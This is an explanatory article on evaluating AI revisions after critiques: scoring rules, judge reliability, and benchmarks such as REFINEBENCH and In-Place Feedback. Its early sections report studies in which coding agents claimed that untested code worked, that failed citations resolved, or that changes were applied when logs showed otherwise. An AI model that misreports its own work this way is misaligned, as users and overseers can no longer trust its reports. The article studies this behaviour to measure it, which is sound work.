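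These results look much better than those of Advani's judges, but the set-ups differ a lot. Advani asked older models for a verdict on a whole task, while FaithDetector checks individual claims. The researchers tested FaithDetector on a separate sample, but it came from the same collection of sessions that supplied the categories. FaithDetector also missed about one in eight of the unfaithful claims that the annotators had identified.

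### Reports that admit failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that admissions of failure are more reliable than claims of success. The benchmark had coding agents build new agents, add features to existing ones or improve their performance. The coding agents received feedback on their drafts, and hidden tests then scored the version they delivered.

For the building and improvement tasks, the researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with the records. A report counted as false only if it conflicted with the agent's actions, the delivered files or feedback the agent had already received, not merely because the work later failed the hidden tests.

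The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the nine had been spread at random over all 61 reports, the chance of that split would be about 1.6%. Part of the difference is almost automatic, however, because an agent that admits its work is unfinished makes fewer claims that a record could contradict. The records didn't contradict the other 31 completion reports, but that doesn't show that the work was good. On the building tasks, the delivered agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden tests.

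Six of the nine false reports came from the building tasks. In four of those, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version of the code, or of the relevant part, had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run.

The delivered agents also made false claims. On the feature-adding tasks, they did so in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything. The instructions for one of these tasks warned that claiming an outcome the agent hadn't reached would score worse than admitting the failure. An agent delivered for that task still described a change as applied exactly once, although the log showed it had never been applied.

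### Lies, unchecked inferences and summaries of intention

Most of the detailed cases look more like unchecked inferences than lies. The agent in the database case made an edit that should have worked and reported that it had worked. The same explanation fits the AgentSWE reports about code whose final version was never run. The logs can't settle whether any of these reports was a lie, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and the logs contain only what the agent did, saw and wrote.

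Some false reports may describe what the model intended to do rather than what it did. Gong and colleagues examined 432 pull requests with partly or clearly mismatched descriptions, and the most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that weren't in the code. They advise reviewers to check that the pull request contains any changes and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". An agent that writes its description first and then stops early would leave this kind of mismatch. Something similar could happen in a chat when a model puts its list of changes above the revised text, because it writes the list before it makes the changes.

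A model's list of changes can also describe a different draft from the one that is used. In one AgentSWE run, GPT-5.5 listed improvements it had made to a file in the fourth round. The evaluation automatically selected the third-round version because it had scored higher, and there the file was identical to the one GPT-5.5 had started with. A user who returns to an earlier draft but keeps the latest list of changes would have the same problem.

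Other cases are harder to explain as a missing check, because the model had already received information that contradicted its claim. Qwen3.6 said a web-research agent was complete and validated and that all its citations resolved. One round earlier, it had received scores of 5 out of 100 on both test cases and feedback that no citations matched. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own notes listed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The log can't rule out that the models lost track of this information in a long session. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48.17% of the self-reporting episodes they studied.

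An agent's later admission doesn't settle the matter, because "I should have checked" is also an output produced in response to a challenge and may be no more accurate than the first report. Stronger evidence would be a reasoning trace (the working that some models write before they answer) in which the model notes that the fix is missing and then decides to claim it anyway. Advani describes less clear-cut traces from Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success in the customer-service tasks. In them, the model argued that the task was complete instead of verifying it.

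Advani also found that false claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Agents may make fewer false claims when they are likely to be caught. A simpler explanation is that the agent learned from the customer's check that the fix had failed, and could correct itself before the task ended. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

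Training may encourage false reports even if no model intends to deceive. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour working code and responses that sound complete because honest reporting is harder to measure, but they did not test this. Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work. Their test would compare an overstated report, a faithful one and one that hedges everything, all describing the same work. It includes the hedged report because a model penalised only for false claims could learn to claim almost nothing.

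### Reports on prose revisions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns code or other tasks that agents carry out with tools. There seems to be no published test of how often models misreport their revisions of prose. The chat annotations by Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't include a separate rate for false claims of a fix.

The nearest results come from tests of older models on scientific papers. In *Re3* (2024), GPT-4 received a full list of the edits to a document and summarised them. It left out 21% of the edits, and 4% of its sentences had factual problems. That suggests omissions may be more common than inventions, but GPT-4 was working from a list of edits it hadn't made. *ARIES* (2023) compared edits that a GPT model wrote in response to peer reviews with edits by the papers' real authors. Of the model's edits, 21% contained what the researchers labelled "promises", compared with 6% of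 the authors' edits. A promise inside a paper differs from a false report about a finished revision, though both can give the reader an announcement instead of a change.

Peer review would suit the missing test, because authors usually send reviewers a letter listing their changes. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, describes ensuring that such responses are faithful to the manuscript and followed by actual revisions as a central challenge. A researcher could split a model's letter into separate claims and check each against the old and new manuscripts.

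Many claims about text edits would be easier to check than claims about code. Anyone with both versions of the Apollo paragraph can see whether the model replaced "EVA" with "moonwalk", without running anything. Verifying a claim such as "I checked the date against NASA's website" would still require a log, and "I improved the flow" is too vague to check.

Another option is to rely less on the model's report of its changes. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, 2023) presents an editor in which the model proposes each edit inside the document for the writer to accept or reject. In usability studies, it led to more accurate editing than a standard chat interface. A writer using it on the Apollo paragraph would see that no edit changes "EVA", even if the model claims otherwise, but would still need to know that "seven years" is wrong.

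## Scoring whether each point was addressed

A model's report of its own fixes can be wrong, so measuring how well a revision followed a critique requires checking the revision itself. Evaluators usually split the critique into points, then give a person or a model judge the original, one point and the revision. The rater scores the revision on that point using a fixed scale, and evaluators combine the scores into a rate. Choices in this procedure can change the rate by tens of percentage points even when the revisions stay the same.

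### Splitting the critique into points

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a sample review that shows how awkward splitting a critique into points can be. The review was written by a model and covers a research paper on bias in predictions from tables of data. In one sentence, the reviewer complains that the paper doesn't explain how its researchers chose their examples or how they flipped the labels. That is two points, since a revision could explain one and not the other. The reviewer later repeats both complaints as requests in one of its suggestions for improvement. A rater who scored the review line by line would count these problems twice and give double credit for fixing them.

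Scoring feedback one sentence at a time avoids arguments about where a point ends. *PARASTUDENT* (Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study how beginners revise their code after feedback from an AI tutor. But some of the tutor's sentences remind students of the goal or offer general encouragement to think about a concept, and a student who changes nothing in response to one of these hasn't necessarily ignored a request.

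Feedback is easiest to split into points when it arrives in pieces. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the conference's peer reviews and sent reviewers suggestions for making their comments clearer. There were usually three or four suggestions per review, each attached to the comment it was about, so each could serve as one point.

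Whoever does the splitting should also leave mistaken points, such as the one about Collins, out of the count.

### What the rater needs to see

A rater needs the original to tell a repaired problem from one that was never there. The rater also needs the whole revision to notice a missing follow-on change, such as a "seven years" that should have been updated but wasn't.

Li and colleagues' annotators had full research papers to compare, so they matched each issue to the corresponding paragraphs in the original and revised versions and compared only those. This makes the work manageable, but it can miss a fix that the model made in another section.

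The model's own note is best left out, given Advani's evidence that confident wording sways judges. Making the rater point to evidence before deciding also helps. Niousha and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4.1, a summary of the code changes and required it to write a rationale based on them before it gave a label.

### Choosing a scale

Suppose the Apollo critique contains only the two valid points, the wrong year and the undefined "EVA", and a model returns this:

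> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. […] Their extravehicular activity (EVA) lasted about two and a half hours. […] The landing came seven years after Kennedy's 1961 speech.

The revision corrects the year in one place, but the paragraph now contradicts itself. The revision also spells out "EVA", but a reader who didn't know the abbreviation may not know what an extravehicular activity is either. Both points are only partly addressed. A different model corrects the year and "seven years" but leaves "EVA" unchanged.

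| Scoring rule | Both points half done | Year fixed, EVA ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Yes only if fully addressed | 0 of 2 (0%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Absent = 0, partial = ½, full = 1 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Yes if any part is addressed | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

A revision that partly addresses every point in a critique can score 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on how much credit a partial change gets. The scoring rule can also change which of two revisions scores higher. Researchers use both strict rules, which give partial changes no credit, and lenient rules, which give them full credit. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, annotators had to answer No if the revision had done only one of two requested things. Thakkar and colleagues counted a suggestion as incorporated if the reviewer had clearly used some part of it. A high rate under the lenient rule and a low one under the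 strict rule could therefore describe equally good revisions.

The three-level scale keeps information that a yes-or-no score loses, but giving half credit for a partial fix is arbitrary. For example, a changed date that now contradicts another sentence arguably deserves less than half. Reporting separate counts of absent, partial and full fixes avoids having to decide how much a partial fix is worth.

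Finer scales are harder to apply consistently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their model judge score revisions from 1 to 5. A 1 means the revision ignored the feedback, a 2 that it tried and failed badly, a 3 that it missed key parts, a 4 that it left minor gaps, and a 5 that it carried out the feedback fully "without degrading quality". A rater could defend giving the leftover "seven years" a 3 as a missed key part or a 4 as a minor gap. The top mark also depends on the rest of the text, so a revision that handled the year perfectly but turned kilograms into pounds shouldn't get a 5 for the year.

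Averaging such scores also hides differences between them, since two 3s have the same mean as a 1 and a 5. The study's published rates come instead from a separate true-or-false verdict by the same judge. The judge's instructions don't state which scores should go with "true", so whether a partial fix was enough depended on the judge's own interpretation.

### Following the wording and solving the problem

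A rater who looks for the critique's words in the revision will reject some valid fixes, such as "moonwalk" for "EVA", and accept some faulty ones, such as a "1969" that conflicts with "seven years".

In one example from the ICLR experiment, a reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system replied that the paper already had results for Llama 2 and asked whether these answered the question. The reviewer then changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a named dataset. The system hadn't suggested that question, but the reviewer was no longer asking for results the paper already contained.

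In the other example, a reviewer had complained that a method was limited to classifying images. The system recommended asking how the method might extend to other tasks and drafted two example questions. The reviewer left the complaint unchanged and pasted both questions below it. This makes the comment more useful to the paper's authors, as intended, but copying the questions is little evidence that the reviewer thought about the suggestion.

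The model that judged incorporation was instructed to return "false" whenever the original comment still appeared verbatim. Read literally, that rule would reject the pasted questions, which Thakkar and colleagues present as a success. The rule sensibly catches untouched comments, but it fails when the right fix is to add to the comment.

Niousha and colleagues separate the two matters with two labels. For each sentence of feedback, the judge first marks whether it influenced the student's next edit. If so, the judge also marks whether the edit applied it correctly. For a message with N sentences, where rₘ is 1 if sentence m influenced the edit and sₘ is 1 if the student applied it correctly, the scores are:

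Relevance = (1/N) Σ rₘ

Success = Σ rₘsₘ / Σ rₘ

The success score counts only the feedback sentences that the student used. If each of the two Apollo points were one sentence of feedback, a revision that fixed the dates and ignored EVA would score ½ on relevance and 1 on success. A reviser who acts on one easy point in ten would look excellent if only the success score were reported.

For the relevance label, annotators had to mark whether the feedback directly motivated the edit, but they had only the feedback and the code before and after. The students could also see which automatic tests had failed, so a student who corrected a loop after reading a test result would look the same as one who corrected it after reading the tutor's message. Establishing what caused a fix requires a comparison with revisions made without the feedback.

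### Combining the labels

Even with every label settled, there are several ways to turn them into a rate. Using one set of labels, Thakkar and colleagues report all of the following:

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who updated their review and used at least one suggestion | 89% |
| Average share of suggestions used by a reviewer who updated | 69.3% |
| Reviewers who received suggestions and used at least one | 23.6% |
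| All suggestions sent | 17.7% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows comes mostly from reviewers who received suggestions but never updated their review, because the first two rows exclude them. Excluding unchanged outputs from an evaluation of models would be the same mistake.

Averaging over reviewers also gives a different figure from pooling all suggestions, though this difference is smaller. The reviewers who updated received 18,322 suggestions and used 12,222, or 66.7%, a little below the 69.3% average over reviewers. Reviewers with few suggestions tended to use a larger share of them, and the average gives a reviewer with one suggestion as much weight as a reviewer with ten.

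### Checking a model judge against people

Language models have been used for several years to judge whether a revision addresses feedback. In their 2023 work on training with written feedback, Scheurer and colleagues generated several refinements of a summary and asked a language model whether each one incorporated the feedback, yes or no. They used the probability the model gave to "yes" to choose the best refinement. People also judged whether the feedback was incorporated. Human labels matter because a model's "yes" is useful only if it roughly matches a careful person's judgment.

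The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same label. It can be misleading when most points get the same label. Suppose a person finds that revisions addressed 90 of 100 points. A judge that always answers "yes" agrees with the person on 90% of the points but misses all 10 failures.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

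Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of yes and no answers. For the judge that always answers "yes", pₑ is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. A judge that catches six of the ten failures and wrongly rejects six of the 90 successes also agrees with the person 90% of the time. But it answers "yes" 88 times, so pₑ = 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.804, and kappa is 0.49.

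For the ICLR experiment, Thakkar and colleagues labelled 222 suggestions by hand, from 63 randomly chosen reviews that the reviewers had updated. They then compared these labels with those of the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5:

| | Judge: incorporated | Judge: not incorporated |
|---|---|---|
| Person: incorporated | 130 | 2 |
| Person: not incorporated | 13 | 77 |

The paper reports an accuracy of 92%, though 15 disagreements in 222 suggestions gives slightly over 93%. The counts imply a kappa of about 0.86, which is high. The paper's false positive rate of 5.9% is the 13 false positives divided by all 222 suggestions. The judge marked as incorporated 14% of the 90 suggestions that the person had marked as not incorporated, and this rate is more relevant for catching ignored feedback.

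The researchers re-examined the 15 disagreements and concluded that the human labeller had been wrong in ten. In eight of these, the labeller had missed an incorporation that the judge found, and in the other two, the judge correctly found none. The remaining five were matters of opinion. In these, the judge accepted a partial incorporation that the labeller thought insufficient, so the right label depends on whether the scale is strict or lenient.

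This is good evidence that the judge was accurate, and a warning against treating one person's labels as the truth. It probably overstates the judge's accuracy a little, because the researchers describe rechecking only the disagreements, so any mistake that the person and the judge both made would still have counted as correct. Also, the revisers were people who rewrote a few comments in a short text. A judge could do worse on a model's revision of a long document, where everything may have moved.

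Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a judge's reliability can depend heavily on the feedback. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.81 on answers in which the researchers had planted an error (94 usable examples). On complaints from real conversations, kappa was only 0.24 (63 usable examples).

A likely reason is that the planted errors came with feedback that gave the correct fix, so the judge could check whether the fix was there. Real users often write only something like "that is incorrect". A revision can then change the answer and appear to respond to the complaint but still be wrong, and detecting the error requires knowledge of the subject. Kappa can also drop sharply after a few disagreements if nearly all the labels are "yes", and the paper doesn't give the counts needed to see how much this contributed. Either way, the verdicts on real conversations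 are rough estimates, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge.

Niousha and colleagues ran a smaller check, in which two of the researchers independently labelled 50 pairs of feedback and edit. Their agreement with GPT-4.1 was "moderate to substantial". The team also measured agreement between the two researchers, which shows how far careful humans differ on the same question. With 50 pairs, a handful of changed labels would move kappa noticeably, and the success label applies to only some of the 50. Still, this is a check against people, which the annotations in *Seq@K* lack.

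### Revisions made without the critique

A reliable judge can establish that a problem is gone, but not that the critique was the reason, because a capable model can improve a text without following the critique, as Kim and colleagues noted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often this happens.

The test set began with 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by swapping a cause with its effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a condition. For example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts could lose its restriction to inactive ones and delete every account. People checked 64 of the faulty answers and agreed that 92% were wrong. The planted errors were much less reliable in a separate set of creative-writing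 answers (59%), so the main results leave that set out.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the complaints, in the style of a user typing quickly. The fullest version gave the fix, a weaker one only named the problem, and the weakest only said the answer was wrong. Two models then revised each faulty answer, once with a complaint and once without. The judge saw the fullest complaint in both cases, so it could check for the right fix even if the reviser had not seen it.

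The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They had kept complaints about objective problems, such as factual errors, and removed those about personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later wants it to be vegan.

| Reviser and data | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Share of the remaining problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
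| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 36% |

(The paper's text has 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, but its breakdown by kind of error averages to the figures in the table.)

The no-feedback column shows that Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the same problems without being told what they were, so the 95.6% with feedback doesn't show near-perfect use of feedback. The prompt for the no-feedback revisions did help somewhat, since it told the model to identify gaps and inaccuracies. A general request to improve an answer may lead a model to look for errors it would otherwise have missed.

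The gain from feedback was 9.3 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 31.6 for Qwen3-8B. That doesn't mean that the smaller model was better at using feedback, because it had far more unsolved problems to begin with. The last column divides the gain by the share left unsolved without feedback:

(with feedback − without feedback) / (100% − without feedback)

The two models had similar results on planted errors, but Qwen3-8B removed a much smaller share of the remaining real complaints. The low kappa makes the rows for real complaints less certain.

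When Gemini 3 Flash was told only that its answer was wrong, it fixed about three percentage points more of the planted errors than it did with no complaint. Some of the benefit of a critique therefore comes from indicating that an error exists.

These figures are averages and don't show why a particular revision succeeded. Suppose a model changes the date of the Moon landing from 1968 to 1969 after a critique. If it also corrects the year in 18 of 20 runs without the critique, the original correction is poor evidence that the model used the critique. Requests that a model would rarely fulfil by chance, such as replacing "EVA" with "moonwalk", make better tests.

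The study also doesn't show that the successful revisions were sound in other respects. The two annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, said they couldn't guarantee there were no regressions because the answers covered too many subjects in too much detail. The 95.6% is therefore best read as the rate of solved problems, not of revisions that were safe to accept.

### Asking which revision is better

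Asking a judge which of two revisions is better is easier than scoring each point, but the judge's preference may not match how many problems each revision fixes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs of revisions after seeing the conversation but not the complaint. When Gemini 3 Flash revised answers with planted errors, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties, even though the revisions made with feedback solved more of the problems.

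A judge can reasonably prefer the version without feedback if both versions fixed the error, so the researchers looked at the 205 cases in which only the version with feedback fixed it. The judge picked that version in 54.6% of them. On real complaints, it did so in 34% of 215 such cases.

When the planted errors were the only difference between an o3 answer and its corrupted copy, the same judge chose the intact answer in 97% to 99% of cases. Once a model has rewritten both texts, the judge has to weigh a single wrong condition against better headings and smoother sentences. According to a model that classified the changes, revisions made with feedback had a larger share of substantive changes and a smaller share of stylistic ones than revisions made without it.

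A judge may also miss errors that a similar model couldn't find when revising. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. It picked the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without feedback in its own revision, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. This makes the value of critiques harder to measure, since a critique is most valuable when the model wouldn't have found the problem by itself.

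The worst of these results call for caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro also decided which revisions had fixed the error, so a "wrong" preference is a disagreement between two verdicts by the same model. The per-point verdict is more credible on planted errors, where it agreed well with people. It didn't agree well with them on real complaints, so the 34% could partly reflect mistakes in deciding which version should have won. The problem also isn't universal, since the judge picked the corrected version 95.2% of the time in a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

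### Complaints that disappear from the next review

Li and colleagues provide evidence against relying on another shortcut, which is to have the revised text reviewed again and take it as a sign that a complaint was dealt with if it is missing from the new review or the score has gone up.

One study simulated academic publishing with DeepSeek models. One model wrote papers, another reviewed them, and papers with an average score below 6 out of 10 went back for revision based on the reviews. For 22 model-written papers, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 after one revision, and all had passed after two rounds.

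Human annotators then compared the 22 originals with their revisions, issue by issue. They excluded 56 issues that no change of text could have resolved. Of the other 174, the revisions improved 81, or 46.6%. If the 56 excluded issues are counted, because reviewers did raise them, the share improved falls to 35%. An issue can be improved without being fully resolved, so the share fully resolved may have been lower.

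Li and colleagues take the result as support for the higher scores, and it does suggest that the revisions made the papers better. But it's much weaker evidence that the revisions followed the reviews, because the papers got through even though more than half of the fixable issues showed no improvement.

Scores can rise for reasons other than a revision addressing its reviews. The papers sent back were those with low scores, and some would probably have scored higher on a second reading without changes. Better wording can also raise scores. When the researchers had a model polish the wording of human-written papers while preserving the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 with 40% of the text polished. That is nearly as large as the gain from revising the model-written papers in response to reviews, although the papers were different. Judged by score alone, a purely cosmetic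 edit could therefore be mistaken for a substantial correction.

A missing complaint is weak evidence that a problem was fixed, because reviewers of the same text complain about different things. In the sample review, one simulated reviewer objected that the paper's structure was repetitive, and another reviewer of the same version didn't mention it. If the second reviewer had seen the paper a round later, the repetition would have seemed fixed.

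To find out how often complaints vanish by chance, a researcher could send the unchanged original through review again and count how many of the old complaints return. A more direct method would be to give the new reviewer the list of old complaints and ask whether each problem is still there.

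## Partial correction when a critique raises several problems

Suppose ten revisions each respond to a five-point critique, and together they address 45 of the 50 points, or 90%. The number of revisions that address every point could be anywhere from five to nine. It is nine if one revision missed all five of its points, and five if the missed points were spread across five revisions.

A writer who plans a final edit anyway may care mostly about the share of points fixed, because each fixed point leaves less to do. The share of revisions that address every point matters more when nobody will check the revision, for example when a program runs the revised code immediately. One share doesn't determine the other. In the *Seq@K* annotations, 44% of revisions met every request and 34% met only some, but the share of requests met is unknown.

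### How small misses add up

If a model fixes each of a critique's n points with probability p, and success on one point doesn't affect the others, it fixes all of them with probability pⁿ. For five points at 90% each, that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Chance of fixing each point | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
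| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

If a revision has an independent 90% chance of addressing each of five points, 33% of revisions will miss exactly one (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1). About four in five incomplete revisions therefore miss only one point, and the user has to check all five to find it.

Failures to address different points are not always independent. They cluster when something spoils the whole revision, such as a task that is too hard for the model or an answer that stops halfway. Clustering raises the share of complete revisions because the failures are concentrated in fewer revisions. If the points conflict, so that fixing one makes another worse, the failures spread over more revisions and fewer are complete. With five points per critique and 90% of them addressed overall, the share of complete revisions can be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

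Points also differ in difficulty. A critique might contain four typos and a request to find a source for a claim. If the model always fixes the typos and finds the source half the time, it addresses 90% of the points on average but addresses every point in only 50% of its revisions.

### Removing named words

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) ran an early controlled test of which models could use feedback at all. A program generated sentences with up to ten offensive words, and the model had to remove up to three specific ones. A revision counted as correct only if it exactly matched a program-generated target sentence, so a partial correction received no credit.

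The researchers tested four sizes of GPT-3 and of InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. At the largest size, an estimated 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 matched the target 38.5% of the time and InstructGPT 35.6%. None of the smaller models got above 8.7%, and the researchers used only the largest size in their other experiments.

Exact match gives the same score to an omission and an extra edit. Suppose a sentence contains "idiot", "moron" and "fool", and the model has to remove the first two. A revision that keeps "moron" is a partial correction, and one that removes all three words makes a collateral change, but both score zero. A revision that removes the right words but drops a comma would also score zero.

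Very different behaviours could therefore produce the 38.5%. If every sentence had three words to remove and the model changed nothing else, it would get this score by removing each word 73% of the time. A model that always removed the named words but often altered the rest of the sentence could get the same score. In a later experiment with summaries, Scheurer and colleagues used a more informative count, recording separately whether a revision incorporated at least one point of the feedback, more than one, or all of it.

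### Checklists with about ten items

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2025) provides the most direct comparison of the two rates. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including mathematics, statistics, law and the humanities. Many come from exams, such as the California bar exam and essay papers from South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the answer, 9.9 on average. Models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers corrected them. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 checklist questions and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

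A model writes an answer, and GPT-4.1 marks each checklist item as met or not. In guided refinement, the model then receives the items it failed and revises, for up to four rounds. In self-refinement, it revises without being told what is wrong, and can stop at any point. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every item.

| Model | First answer | One guided round | Two guided rounds | Four guided rounds | Four rounds without guidance |
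|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 98.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 76.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 94.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 79.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 69.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 30.1 | 1.0 |

Even the best models left roughly one answer in five incomplete after a single guided round, but they completed most of those answers when they received the remaining items again. Llama 3.1 8B was much less likely to complete its partial corrections after another request.

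After one round of revision, Claude Opus 4 met 95.6% of the items, but only 76.9% of its answers met every item. The 95.6% also overstates the effect of revision, because the first answers had already met 63% of the items. Revision cut the share of failed items from 37% to 4.4%, so it fixed about 88% of them, or slightly more if it also broke any items that had been met.

The misses clustered in a minority of the answers. About 72% of the initially incomplete answers met every item after the critique, assuming that the answers already complete stayed complete. The incomplete answers had failed about four and a half items each on average, so if the model had fixed each item independently 88% of the time, only about 57% of them would have met every item.

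GPT-5's misses were concentrated in a minority of answers, so something other than skipped points probably caused them. After four rounds it met 81.1% of the items overall and met every item in 79.0% of the answers, so the remaining 21% of answers met only about a tenth of their items on average. Missing or truncated answers would produce that pattern. The researchers capped outputs at 10,000 tokens (word fragments), which may not have been enough for a model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-5's score is therefore weak evidence that it follows critiques badly.

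The share of complete answers can also rise while the share of items met falls. Between the first and second guided rounds, Llama 3.1 405B went from 45.0% to 54.9% complete answers, but the share of items it met fell from 82.8% to 78.3%. This happened because the incomplete answers got worse, meeting about half of their items instead of about two-thirds.

GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with human ones 90% of the time. A judge that wrongly rejected one item in ten would pass only about a third of perfect ten-item answers, so with scores above 95%, wrong rejections must have been much rarer. Wrong acceptances are harder to rule out, because an item wrongly marked as met drops out of the next round's feedback and the model isn't prompted to revise it. The final scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

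### Problems that the critique leaves out

In another test, Lee and colleagues gave the models only half of the checklist items. The models addressed those items accurately but still struggled with the rest. A user who lists three of six problems therefore cannot count on a model to infer the other three.

A revision that fixes only the three listed problems isn't a partial correction, though, because it has followed the whole critique.

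Self-refinement worked much better when the models were given the complete checklist of what to look for. After four rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 75.8% of the answers with the checklist, compared with 31.3% without it. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4.6% to 48.2%. Both still scored well below their results with guided refinement, in which they were told which items they had failed.

The type of problem may explain the apparent conflict between these results and those of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, whose Gemini model fixed 86.3% of planted errors without receiving a complaint. A planted error is a fault in an otherwise good answer, and many such faults are visible on a careful reading, whereas a checklist item can be a requirement that the answer doesn't address at all, such as a legal issue missing from an essay. An item drafted from a reference answer may also reveal part of the missing content,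 which would make guided refinement easier than following an ordinary critique.

### Corrected and uncorrected cells

Logic puzzles let researchers count exactly how many points of a critique a model addressed. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, first published in October 2025) used 573 puzzles from the ZebraLogic collection. In each puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in each house in a row, what they drink and so on. The answer is a grid with exactly one correct value for every cell.

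After each attempt, a program found the wrong cells and sent a message about the four most critical ones, with the right values, such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". The researchers then compared each attempt with the next and calculated three ratios:

| Ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Feedback acceptance | Of the cells named in the feedback, the share that the next attempt corrected |
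| Correction through reasoning | Of the wrong cells not named in the feedback, the share that the next attempt corrected |
| Correctness preservation | Of the cells that were right, the share that stayed right |

The main tests used three small open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. With feedback sent as ordinary messages, they kept over 90% of their correct cells from one attempt to the next. But they applied less of the feedback as the conversation went on, with the sharpest drop between the fifth and ninth rounds. The share of unnamed errors they corrected eventually fell below 10%. Each message contained the right values, so vague feedback can't explain the missed cells.

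Here too, the share of complete answers was much lower than the share of correct parts. After four rounds, Gemma 3 4B had 77.9% of the cells right but only 27.1% of the grids complete. After nine rounds, it had 95.9% of the cells right and 77.1% of the grids complete.

### Editing the faulty passage

Choi and colleagues suspected that old mistakes in the conversation make feedback harder to apply. In their alternative, the user edits the model's answer directly, replacing the wrong passage and deleting whatever depended on it. The model then continues from the corrected text. For example, a user could change "Alice" to "Eric" in the model's working and delete the deductions that assumed Alice lived in the first house. In the experiments, GPT-5 mini did the editing.

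After nine rounds, this raised the share of complete grids from 77.1% to 90.6% for Gemma, from 69.0% to 92.2% for Qwen and from 65.2% to 79.0% for Llama.

The editor writes the right value into the text, which arguably does part of the model's job. The researchers therefore repeated the test with feedback that identified only the error, such as "the name of House 1 is not Alice". In-place editing still did better, but both methods did much worse than before. On the GPQA science questions, Qwen solved 23.0% with in-place editing and 15.9% with ordinary messages, compared with about 69% and 46% with fuller feedback.

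Another test separated the effect of the edit from the effect of removing the old text: the model received the edited answer in a new message, while its original answer stayed in the conversation. The table gives the percentage of questions solved after nine rounds.

| Model and task | Ordinary feedback | Edited answer, old text still there | Edited answer, old text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
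| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, competition maths | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, competition maths | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |

On GPQA, most of the gain came from the edit, and a user could get that gain in an ordinary chat by correcting the passage and pasting it back. On the maths problems, Qwen improved only when the faulty text was removed. But the last column combines two changes, because the faulty text was removed and the model also continued the edited answer instead of replying to a message about it.

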